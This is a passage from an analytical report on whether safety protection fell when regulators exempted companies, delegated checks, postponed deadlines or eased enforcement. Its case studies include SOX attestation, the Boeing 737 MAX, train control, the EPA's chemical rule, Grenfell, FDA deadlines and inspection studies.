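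Shareholders of every exempt company shared the saving, but the losses fell only on shareholders of the minority that misreported. An exemption can therefore benefit most of the companies it covers, and so be popular with them, even if it does more harm than good in total.

#### Evidence that the check added little

*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about the 2020 exemption. In a difference-in-differences comparison with companies just above the new revenue limit, the newly exempt companies did not report more serious weaknesses in their controls, and they did not have more misstatements or "abnormal accruals". These accruals are accounting entries that a company's business does not readily explain, and they can be a sign of manipulated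 profits. Few newly exempt companies chose to pay for an attestation once it became optional.

That last finding suggests that managers did not think the attestation was worth its price. It is weaker evidence that the attestation was not worth its price to investors. A manager with something to hide has a reason not to hire an auditor, and even an honest manager has little reason to consider losses that would fall on future buyers of the shares.

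The same team had found little benefit from the attestation around the older $75 million limit, in a study they summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They compared companies just above and just below the limit, which should be much alike apart from the attestation. Companies with the attestation paid about 50% more in audit fees and had general overheads about 25% higher. Yet their accounts were no more reliable, and their reports of weak controls were no better at predicting later corrections.

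Another study of small companies, *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?*, found the opposite. It compared changes over time at exempt and non-exempt companies, and found that the quality of accounts deteriorated only at the exempt ones. The finding held when the comparison group contained only the smaller non-exempt companies. Even then, the two groups differed more in size than companies just above and below the limit do, so other differences between small and large companies may explain some of the gap. The comparison near the limit is less affected by such differences, but it is less informative about the smallest companies, which are far below the limit.

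The evidence from restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, is also mixed. GAO found in 2013 that exempt companies had generally restated more often than others since 2005, but small companies tend to have weaker accounting departments with or without an exemption. In SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, companies that were exempt because they were small made material restatements at a rate of 2.5% a year, slightly below the 2.7% for the next size up, which did need attestations. Newly listed exempt companies had a rate of 4%, but they were also younger.

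A 2025 GAO study examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 other companies (59%). GAO warned that the sample could not be generalised to all companies. Even in a representative sample of this size, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in seven. Every company in the sample had restated its accounts, so the comparison cannot show whether exempt companies are more likely to need a correction.

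Like recorded breaches, restatements can fall just because fewer people are checking, and so can the number of weaknesses that exempt companies report.

#### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because exempt companies must still have an outside auditor check their annual accounts. They are exempt from the attestation, a separate examination of the system that produces those accounts. An auditor who checks only the accounts can confirm a year-end bank balance or trace a sample of sales, but would not ordinarily test some of the controls that an attestation covers. So the exemption should do less damage to the published figures than to the early detection of weak systems. McCallen and colleagues mostly measured the figures, whereas Ge and colleagues measured unreported weaknesses and their consequences, so both could be right.

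The attestation was also an imperfect check. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had attestations and later had to restate their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls in time at 34% of these companies and had passed the controls at the rest. Removing a check that misses two in three problems does less harm than removing a reliable one, but catching the other third may still justify the cost.

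The two exemptions also covered different companies. The companies Ge and colleagues studied were very small, and most had never gone through an attestation. Many of those exempted in 2020 had been through several, so they had already built their control systems and had little reason to dismantle them at once. The SEC had in mind businesses such as biotechnology firms that spend years developing a product before selling anything. A company with few sales has fewer ways to misstate them, and its auditor can check a larger share of its transactions directly. These advantages may not last, because controls can decay as staff leave and a biotechnology firm's accounts become more complicated when its first drug goes on sale.

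A few years of data may be too short to detect such decay. Misstatements are uncommon and can take years to discover, so a study of companies near one revenue limit could easily miss a moderate increase. McCallen and colleagues found no evidence of harm, which makes a large and rapid decline unlikely but does not rule out a small or slow one. Overall, the research suggests that the second check did little at most companies that lost it, but mattered at a minority whose managers had not been candid. Regulators cannot easily tell the two groups apart without some check.

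### Boeing's certification of its own aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer in the United States must show that each design meets federal safety standards before airlines can use it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the work. Their company pays them, but they are supposed to act for the government when they approve a design.

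Before 2009, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers to check compliance on its behalf, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a system the FAA created in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, it instead authorised a unit within the company. Boeing selected and managed the unit's members, and the FAA supervised the unit as a whole, with a few dozen staff overseeing about 1,500 people. The safety standards for the aircraft stayed the same, but the system changed who checked that Boeing met them and whom the checkers answered to. This delegation went further than the self-assessment that the EU's AI Act allows for some high-risk systems, because Boeing's employees were exercising the regulator's own powers.

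Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down until the pilots lost control. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

Federal standards do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise and counteract it within about four seconds. The design's safety therefore depended on a judgement about how pilots would react, and someone independent needed to challenge that judgement.

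#### What the House committee found

The transportation committee of the House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. Its evidence about delegation consists mainly of cases in which information known inside Boeing did not reach the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorised employees agreed with the plan.

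In 2015, three years before the first crash, one of Boeing's checkers asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS dangerous. That was the right question, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. The company had people with the knowledge to see the danger, but none of them seems to have had the independence to insist on a change.

The committee also described strong commercial pressure. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised employees, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In terms of the deterrence model, delegation had made the chance of detection depend partly on people whose careers Boeing controlled.

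#### How much delegation explains

These findings are good evidence that delegation let important information stay inside Boeing, but weaker evidence that the crashes would not have happened without it. That depends on what FAA engineers would have done with the 2012 test result, and there is some reason to doubt that their response would have prevented the crashes. After the first crash, the FAA knew how MCAS had behaved, and its own analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency sent pilots a warning and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, a problem that would have remained even if the FAA had taken certification work back from the company.

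Some of the concealment had little to do with delegation. FAA staff themselves decided how much training pilots needed for the new aircraft. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled those staff about MCAS. A company can deceive government officials who rely on it for information, whether or not it also has delegated powers. Indonesian investigators identified nine factors behind the first crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance records.

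An accident inquiry also starts from a failure and works backwards. Investigators have subpoena powers and internal emails, so they can trace a decision in far more detail than a statistical study can. But they do not examine the many designs that passed through the same system without a disaster, and they have no comparison group of aircraft that government engineers certified alone. Because they know about the accident, they may see a clear warning in a message that looked routine at the time. The committee's Democratic majority produced the House report. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transport secretary reported that it considered delegation effective and recommended improving it.

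No American passenger airline had a crash with many deaths between 2009 and early 2025, while Boeing's unit was operating. Supporters of delegation could cite this record, and it is reassuring about aviation as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the 2009 change, because airliners stay in service for decades and most of those flying then had designs the FAA approved before the change. The record also excludes the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad but involved aircraft that had gone through American certification.

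Congress had been moving towards more delegation until the crashes. A law encouraging the FAA to delegate more work took effect on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash. In December 2020 Congress changed course with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve the people a manufacturer selects for its unit, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The FAA must also review a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features. These provisions, which closely follow the committee's findings, keep delegation but make the checkers less dependent on the company they check.

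In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation by managers less likely but had not ruled it out. A month earlier, a door plug had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. That was a manufacturing failure, so it does not directly test the new certification rules.

The FAA had also taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX before delivery. In September 2025 it began to return some of that work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. If both record defects in the same way, their results could be used to compare company and government checks on nearly identical aircraft, a comparison the accident inquiries lacked.

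## Did protection fall when deadlines were moved?

When a government moves a deadline, it may give firms more time to comply or give an authority less time to review products. Postponing compliance prolongs a danger if firms could have been ready sooner. Shortening a review gets products to users earlier but may leave officials too little time to find faults. The evidence on postponement comes from railways, chemical plants and building safety, and the evidence on faster review comes from medicines.

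### Automatic train control in the United States

In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous toxic chemicals. The system tracks a train's position and speed, warns the driver of a lower speed limit ahead, and stops the train if the driver does not respond. It must prevent trains from colliding with each other, derailing because of excessive speed, running through a wrongly set switch, or entering sections of track where people are working.

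The railroads argued that they could not meet the deadline. One company's locomotives routinely run on another's track, and no existing system worked across the whole network. They had to develop one, acquire radio frequencies for it and put up thousands of antennas. In 2013 the federal communications regulator delayed construction of the antennas over their possible effects on historic and tribal sites. GAO accepted much of this case. It reported that year that most railroads would miss the deadline, and suggested that Congress allow extensions for individual railroads. Critics of the law also pointed to an official estimate that train control would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits. That was an argument for repealing the requirement and had no bearing on how long the work would take.

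As the deadline approached, several large railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals rather than break the law. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed their equipment, acquired their frequencies and trained their staff. Each railroad had to submit a schedule with yearly milestones, and the Federal Railroad Administration could fine it for falling behind. By the end of 2020 train control was working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles the law covered.

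On 18 December 2017, during the extension, an Amtrak train came off a bridge near DuPont, Washington, and several carriages fell onto a motorway. It was the first train to carry paying passengers on a new, faster route, and it had entered a curve with a 30 mph limit at about 78 mph. Three passengers died, and 65 people on the train and the road were injured. Sound Transit, the local agency that owned the track, had finished the system's trackside and locomotive work but was still connecting it to the dispatching centre. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment* (2019) that a working system would have stopped the train before the curve.

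The driver knew about the curve and planned to start braking at a sign one mile before it. He missed the sign, which blended into a signal box behind it. Half a mile from the curve, an alarm he had never heard before went off, and he spent most of the next 20 seconds working out what it meant. According to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, the NTSB found that the probable cause was Sound Transit's failure to protect the curve by other means while train control was missing. Sound Transit could have done so cheaply. The NTSB suggested that an extra sign near the braking point might have prompted the driver to slow down, and it recommended simulator training on unfamiliar locomotives.

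A second fatal crash followed in February 2018 at Cayce, South Carolina. A wrongly set switch sent an Amtrak train into a parked freight train, killing two of the Amtrak crew. Train control is designed to prevent this kind of collision, but the freight railroad that owned the line had turned off the signals there to install it. Some of the danger therefore came from the installation work, and an earlier deadline would have changed when that danger arose without removing it.

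METRO Magazine reported that, according to the NTSB's chairman, the DuPont derailment was the third involving a speeding passenger train that the board had investigated since 2013. He said train control could have prevented all three. The other two, in New York in December 2013 and Philadelphia in May 2015, together killed 12 people. Both happened before the original deadline, so the extension did not cause them.

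The extension contributed to the DuPont crash, because the 2008 law would otherwise have barred the train from using that line without train control. Keeping the original deadline still might not have saved lives overall. If railroads had stopped their passenger services in January 2016, many travellers would have driven instead, and driving kills far more people per mile. But this argument applies only to services that people already relied on. The DuPont route was new, and Amtrak could have kept its trains on the old route until train control was ready.

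### The postponed rule on chemical accidents

In 2017 the EPA postponed a safety rule because it wanted time to decide whether to keep it. The agency had issued the rule on 13 January, in the last week of the Obama administration. The rule covered about 12,500 plants that handle dangerous chemicals, and required more thorough accident investigations and audits, closer coordination with local emergency services, and more information for the public. The EPA had written it after several disasters, including a 2013 explosion at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, that killed 15 people, 12 of them first responders.

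The new administration put off the rule's effective date three times, first by a week, then by 90 days, and finally by 20 months, to 19 February 2019. Environmental groups, a steelworkers' union and several states challenged the third delay, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in *Air Alliance Houston, et al v. EPA, et al* (2018).

The court relied first on the Clean Air Act, which lets the EPA suspend a rule for no more than three months while it reconsiders it. The EPA argued that it also had a general power to set effective dates, but the court held that a general power could not override a specific limit. The general power also required dates to assure compliance "as expeditiously as practicable". The EPA had not tried to work out how much time the plants needed. It had chosen 20 months to give itself time to reconsider the rule, and the court called the delay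 "calculated to enable non-compliance".

Under the ruling, the EPA could have made what the court called a substantive amendment and adjusted the dates to match, but it would have had to give reasons for departing from its earlier safety findings. The delay changed no requirement but lifted every obligation due before 2019. The court treated it as having the effect of a repeal without the justification a repeal would need. It held that an agency may not use "delay tactics to effectively repeal a final rule" and so avoid the procedure for repealing it.

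The court also found the EPA's reasoning contradictory. The agency had argued that the delay would spare companies a substantial burden, but also that little protection would be lost because most of the important requirements were not due until later. The court answered that if companies would otherwise have been spending money to prepare, the delay was stopping real safety work. It also rejected the EPA's claim that the delay merely preserved the status quo, because the delay had to be compared with the rule taking effect on schedule, not with having no rule.

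Nobody has measured how many accidents the delay allowed. When it proposed the rule, the EPA estimated that chemical releases caused $274.7 million a year in damage at the plants themselves, and that the rule would cost $131.2 million a year. The rule would therefore have had to prevent 48% of that damage to pay for itself, although the damage estimate excluded emergency response, lost productivity and environmental harm. The EPA expected fewer and smaller accidents but could not say how many fewer. The main requirement due during the delay was coordination with emergency services, which took effect about six months late, in September 2018.

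The judges described their ruling as narrow, and it did not stop the EPA from repealing most of the accident prevention requirements, including independent audits, before they were due to apply. The agency repealed them in December 2019, but because of the ruling it had to use the full procedure and defend its decision openly. A 2024 rule brought many of the requirements back.

### Fire safety guidance before Grenfell

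The delay before the Grenfell Tower fire concerned a deadline the British government had set for itself. England's Building Regulations require external walls to resist the spread of fire, and guidance called Approved Document B explains how to meet that requirement. A 2009 fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people, and in 2013 the coroner recommended that the government clarify the guidance on external walls. The minister replied that a new edition would appear in 2016 or 2017.

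The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) traced what happened to that promise.

| Date | Officials' plan | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Publish a new edition of the guidance | 2016 or 2017 |
| March 2015 | Finish the research, then review the fire safety rules | Work to continue throughout 2018 |
| September 2015 | Merge the work into a wider review of building rules | October 2017 for simpler guidance, October 2019 for technical changes |
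| April 2016 | Continue with the wider review | Mid-2018 for guidance, 2019 for regulations |

On 14 June 2017, while the new edition was still unpublished, fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people. The UK government apologised in its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025) for the state's failure to keep the residents safe.

The inquiry found that the government's drive to cut regulation had contributed to the delay. Under a policy called "one in, one out", a department that imposed a new cost on business had to remove an equal cost elsewhere. A later version required twice as much. Officials believed that even a clearer version of the guidance would count as a cost, because builders would have to spend time reading it. They merged the work into the wider review partly so that savings elsewhere could offset any costs. The cost accounting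 therefore hindered a simplification that might have improved safety.

Former ministers disputed this account. Eric Pickles, who ran the department until 2015, told the inquiry that applying the policy to the Building Regulations would have been "ludicrous". Another minister thought that clearer guidance would itself have counted as deregulation. The inquiry preferred the officials' evidence because documents from the time supported it, including letters in which Pickles asked for clearance under the policy to change building rules. The department also accepted that the policy had left officials feeling unable to propose new regulation. The inquiry concluded that the policy had inhibited officials from giving ministers candid advice on safety, which it called "a matter of serious concern".

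The delay had other causes besides the policy. Another housing review took up much of the staff's time, and the department had no system for tracking coroners' recommendations. The official who drafted the reply to the coroner believed that the guidance was already clear, and he did not explain her concerns properly to ministers. She had asked for a review of one part of the guidance, but officials offered ministers only a full review, which would take years, and never told them that waiting might endanger lives.

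It is uncertain whether an on-time edition would have prevented the fire. Builders finished recladding the tower in 2016, so guidance published in 2016 or 2017 would probably have come too late. The narrower review that the coroner wanted could have come in time to help, but only if it had also dropped Class 0, the fire test on which the guidance relied to accept cladding panels. The government had repeatedly heard that this test was unsuitable, and clearer wording that kept it would have left the danger in place. The inquiry also blamed decades of government failure, incompetence in the refurbishment, and dishonesty by some manufacturers.

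### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Shorter reviews can bring useful products to people sooner. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. From 1997 it aimed to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within six. It could still reject a drug or ask for more evidence, and the legal standard for approval stayed the same.

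Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested the effect of these deadlines in a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. As Harvard Magazine explains, they examined the approval times of new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Once deadlines existed, approvals began to bunch in the last weeks before them. Drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later than drugs approved at other times.

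The FDA objected that the study contained errors. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections but also found mistakes in the agency's records, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He then published new figures, which also included more recent data. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the corrected rates for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline, 15% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 5% of the other 226 drugs.

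Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap that wide would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred, but it depends on so few drugs that the argument over data errors mattered a great deal. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, chance would produce the remaining gap about one time in five.

Even with perfect data, the comparison would not prove that the deadline caused the problems. Drugs with ambiguous safety results take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the last two months before the deadline, and they may be riskier no matter when the FDA approves them. Drugs approved after a missed deadline would make a better comparison, because they were probably just as difficult to review but got more time. But there are few of them, because the agency aims to decide nine cases in ten on time.

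Using richer data, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that these approvals had more safety problems afterwards. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cause this by cutting short the last stage of discussion. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors and still contained clear errors. Two of these critics had also signed the FDA's 2008 response. The evidence that decisions pile up before deadlines is stronger than the evidence that this causes harm, though harm remains a reasonable suspicion.

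The main benefit to weigh against any loss of protection is earlier treatment. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, approving it 14 months sooner prevents nearly 1,200 more deaths. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets, says slow or strict reviews also discourage companies from developing new drugs.

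In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They attributed a loss of at most about 56,000 years to drugs that the FDA approved under the system and that later left the market. The comparison is rough because they converted the first figure from economic gains rather than counting patients who lived longer. Still, the margin is wide enough to suggest that patients gained overall, even if deadlines made some decisions worse.

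Much of that gain may have come from the extra reviewers and not from the deadlines. More staff can finish reviews sooner without spending fewer hours on each application. An authority that has to meet a deadline with the same staff must save time some other way, so a cut in review time is more likely to weaken protection there.

### When extra time helps

A postponement does avoidable harm only for the part of it that firms did not need:

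*extra harm = harm the duty would prevent each year × years of unnecessary delay*

Suppose a rule would prevent four deaths a year, but firms could not comply until two years after the original deadline. If the deadline is postponed by five years, three of those years are unnecessary, and 12 people die whom the rule could have saved. Another eight die during the first two years, but keeping the original deadline would have saved them only if the dangerous activity had stopped. The estimate depends on how soon firms could really comply. Firms know this better than the government does, and they have a reason to exaggerate how long they need.

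Congress dealt with that problem in the railroad extension by requiring milestones and reserving the last two years for companies that had already done most of the work, so a railroad that did nothing could not count on more time. The EPA's delay discouraged preparation, because plants had no interim requirements to meet and a company that kept preparing risked spending money on requirements that might soon disappear. Repeated postponements can also penalise firms that prepared on time, because those firms bear the cost while their competitors wait.

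Delays are harder to judge when they depend on the government's own unfinished work. Firms cannot follow guidance that does not exist, and the EU cited missing technical standards when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. In such cases, extra time helps only if someone finishes the missing work. In England, the fire guidance was repeatedly delayed because officials tied a small, urgent task to a much larger one, and no outside body could hold them to the original promise.

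People also need some protection during the delay. At DuPont, the agencies could have kept trains on the old route or put better signs before the curve without waiting for the train control system to be finished. A legislature could make such temporary safeguards a condition of an extension, and could require new services to comply from the start even if existing ones get more time.

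## Did protection fall when inspection and enforcement were eased?

A government can leave a duty, its paperwork and its deadline unchanged but cut the inspections and penalties that enforce it. The effect on safety is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit firms that already have problems, and governments often ease enforcement in emergencies, when much else is changing. The table ranks five episodes by how well they separate the effect of enforcement from other causes.

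| Episode | What researchers can compare | How well it identifies cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random workplace inspections in California, 1996–2006 | Inspected firms and similar uninspected ones | Well |
| Absence of federal pollution inspectors, 2018–19 | The same power plants in earlier years, and pollutants with and without constant monitoring | Fairly well |
| Relaxed pollution enforcement in the pandemic, 2020 | Counties with many and few industrial sites | Moderately for pollution, poorly for deaths |
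| Fewer workplace inspections in Britain from 2011 | National figures before and after | Poorly |
| Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank before 2023 | Nothing comparable | Very poorly, though the record of events is detailed |

### Random inspections in California

Inspected workplaces often have more injuries than others because accidents and complaints prompt inspections. Comparing a workplace before and after an inspection is also misleading, because injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year even without one. Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, avoided both problems in some of its inspections by choosing firms at random from dangerous industries.

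*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, matched by industry, region and approximate number of employees. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. As an example of how badly logs can mislead, Levine (2012) told a congressional hearing that the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor records.

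Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 16% for injuries and about 8% to 40% for costs (converted from the logarithms in the original). An improvement is therefore fairly certain, though how large it was remains unclear. It lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

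The study found no sign that inspections harmed the businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Estimated employment was 2.7% higher at inspected firms and sales were 0.2% higher, neither clearly different from zero. The evidence is stronger for jobs than for sales, because the confidence interval for employment rules out a fall of much more than 0.5%, while the interval for sales includes a fall of 8%.

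The study was slightly less random than its title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its firms, so they had to build the comparison group, and inspectors had some discretion to skip a firm on the list. For these reasons, a US Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence as moderate. But the two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections, so any remaining bias is probably small.

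#### From adding inspections to removing them

The study measured the effect of inspecting a firm, which may differ in size from the effect of cutting inspections. A firm that fits a guard to a machine after an inspection will probably keep it when inspections stop, so cutting them may do little harm at first.

Suppose an agency permanently makes 1,000 fewer visits a year, each to a different firm that would otherwise have two injuries a year. If each visit would have prevented 9.4% of a firm's injuries for five years, the cut causes 188 extra injuries in its first year. By the fifth year, 5,000 firms have missed a visit and the cut causes 940 extra injuries a year. A government that judged the change after 12 months would see only a fifth of the extra injuries it eventually causes each year.

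The real loss of protection could be larger or smaller than the California figures imply. Levine pointed out that the study did not measure how the threat of inspection affects firms that inspectors never visit. In the deterrence model, a cut that firms know about weakens that threat by lowering every firm's chance of detection. But the study covered only single-site firms in dangerous industries, and an agency that dropped visits to offices would probably lose less protection.

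### A month without federal inspectors

The American government shutdown of 2018–19 was a direct test of removing inspection. The EPA sent most of its staff home from 29 December to 27 January, leaving fewer than 1,000 of its more than 14,000 employees at work. The limits on power plants' pollution stayed the same, but federal inspectors would not be visiting the plants.

In a 2020 draft, *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation*, Zhang, Li and Khanna compared particulate pollution around about 200 coal-fired plants while inspectors were absent with pollution around the same plants on the same dates in the previous five years, allowing for weather and electricity output. Plants did not have to monitor their particulate emissions continuously, so the researchers used satellite readings of haze within three kilometres of each plant. They report in *The Invading Sea* (2025) that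 particulate pollution was 15% to 20% higher during the absence and fell back when the inspectors returned.

Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which smokestack sensors measure continuously even when the EPA is closed, did not rise. This makes the study more convincing, because if the plants had simply burned more coal, both gases should have risen along with particulates. The published version (Zhang, Li and Khanna 2025, *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*) concludes that the plants temporarily cut back their particulate controls. A plant can do this within days, and it saves money.

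The size of the effect is surprising because the federal shutdown did not close state and local agencies, which carried out about 98.5% of air compliance checks in fiscal years 2016 to 2020, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly During Coronavirus* (2021). Plant operators may fear federal penalties more than state ones, or some of the extra haze may have come from other sources nearby. Because the absence was a surprise and lasted only 30 days, the study does not show how firms would adjust to a permanent cut.

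The contrast between the pollutants suggests that a gap in inspection does less damage when a machine records compliance continuously and an authority can read the record later. Automatic logs could do the same for AI systems if they record the relevant failures and somebody eventually checks them.

### The EPA's pandemic policy

On 20 March 2020 the head of the American Petroleum Institute, the main lobby group for the US oil industry, asked President Trump to relax routine environmental reporting. Six days later the EPA's head of enforcement issued a memorandum, *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (Bodine, 2020). The agency did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, sampling, laboratory analysis, training or reporting if it agreed that the pandemic was the cause and the firm supplied supporting documents, according to a summary by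 the American Coatings Association (2020), a trade group. The policy applied from 13 March to 31 August.

The limits on emissions did not change. Kowalski reports in *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases* that Andrew Wheeler, who ran the EPA, described the changes as procedural. But the memorandum also suggested that the agency might not seek penalties for breaches of the limits themselves if the pandemic had caused them.

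#### Pollution near industrial sites

In *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Persico and Johnson (2021) tested the policy's effect by comparing counties with six or more sites reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory to counties with one to five. They expected the policy to matter most where there were many factories to enforce against. The pollution figures came from EPA air monitors, so missing factory reports could not distort them. After the policy began, pollution rose by 11.8% on average in the counties with more sites, relative to the others.

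The obvious objection is that the policy arrived in the same weeks as the lockdowns. Persico and Johnson made several checks:

- They used mobile phone data to allow for how much people in each county had reduced their travel, and they also allowed for stay-at-home orders.
- They made the same comparison for March in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found no similar gap, which makes a seasonal cause unlikely.
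- After a journal rejected an early version because sick workers might explain the rise, they dropped every county with COVID-19 cases before the policy. The result barely changed.
- They looked at factories' records and found that counties where pollution rose had more sites that the EPA had already classed as serious violators.

These checks deal with much of the objection. Less traffic should also have lowered pollution most in large urban counties, which tend to have more factories, so the lockdowns may have hidden part of the effect. But dropping counties with early cases does not fully answer the journal's reviewers, because lockdowns also kept healthy people at home. A plant without its environmental staff might have polluted more under any enforcement policy, so the comparison cannot show whether firms chose not to control pollution or were unable to.

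The EPA rejected the finding. Its spokesperson told Grist that the research gave "no support" for the claim that the policy had increased pollution, and that the agency had opened more than 100 criminal and 460 civil cases between mid-March and the end of July (*The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*). Wheeler said that the policy "did not allow for any increase in emissions at all" (Reilly, 2020, *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*). That correctly described most of the policy's terms, but it doesn't show whether factories kept to their limits once they could stop measuring without a penalty.

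A smaller study by Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, adds weak support for the same conclusion. It found that particulate pollution in Californian counties with oil refineries stayed at its usual level despite the lockdown. It relied on only two pairs of counties, so almost any local difference could explain the result.

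#### Cases and deaths

Persico and Johnson also linked the extra pollution to a 53% rise in COVID-19 cases and a 10.6% rise in deaths. These figures are much less reliable than the pollution figure, as the changes between versions of the paper suggest.

| Version | Rise in fine particles | Rise in COVID-19 cases | Rise in COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persico and Johnson (2020), *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, May | About 12% | Nearly double for each extra microgram per cubic metre | Nearly double for each extra microgram per cubic metre |
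| Persico and Johnson (2020), *The Effects of Increased Pollution on COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, July | 13% | 38.8% | 19.1% |
| Journal article, 2021 | 11.8% (described as "pollution") | 53% | 10.6% |

Between July and publication, the estimate for deaths fell by almost half and the estimate for cases rose, while the pollution estimate hardly changed. Some change is normal as data accumulate, but the death and case estimates are too unstable to rely on heavily.

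A more serious weakness is that the May paper's county data on cases and deaths started on 22 March, only four days before the policy. That is too short a period to show whether the two groups of counties were already following different trends. They may well have been, because counties with six or more sites had about 359,000 people on average, compared with 47,000 in the others, and the virus was spreading through large cities first. Persico and Johnson got similar results when they limited the comparison group to densely populated counties, but only 80 such counties were available.

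The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with other research. The policy was associated with about 0.8 extra micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. *The effects of contemporaneous air pollution on COVID-19 morbidity and mortality* (Austin, Carattini and colleagues, 2023) found that one extra microgram raised COVID-19 hospital admissions by 0.8% on the same day. Exposure over several weeks could do more harm than exposure on one day, but a 53% rise in cases would still require a far stronger effect. Air pollution probably made some infections worse, but the number of deaths the enforcement policy caused remains unknown.

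#### The missing reports

The policy also reduced the information that could have resolved the dispute. In *More Permission to Pollute*, Nost, Breseman and colleagues examined the EPA's compliance database for March and April 2020. Factories carried out about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests than in the same months of 2019, a fall of 40%. Some 16,550 sites filed their water pollution reports late or not at all, but only 325 told the EPA that COVID-19 was the reason. Very few firms therefore used the exemption as the memorandum set out.

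The policy did not cause all of this. More than 350,000 water reports were late or missing, but one of the three previous springs had been worse, and smokestack tests had been declining since 2016. At least eight states had warned that their systems might wrongly mark sites as noncompliant. The drop in smokestack tests is the clearer sign of a change in 2020, though some plants had closed and testers had difficulty getting on site, which would also have reduced the number of tests.

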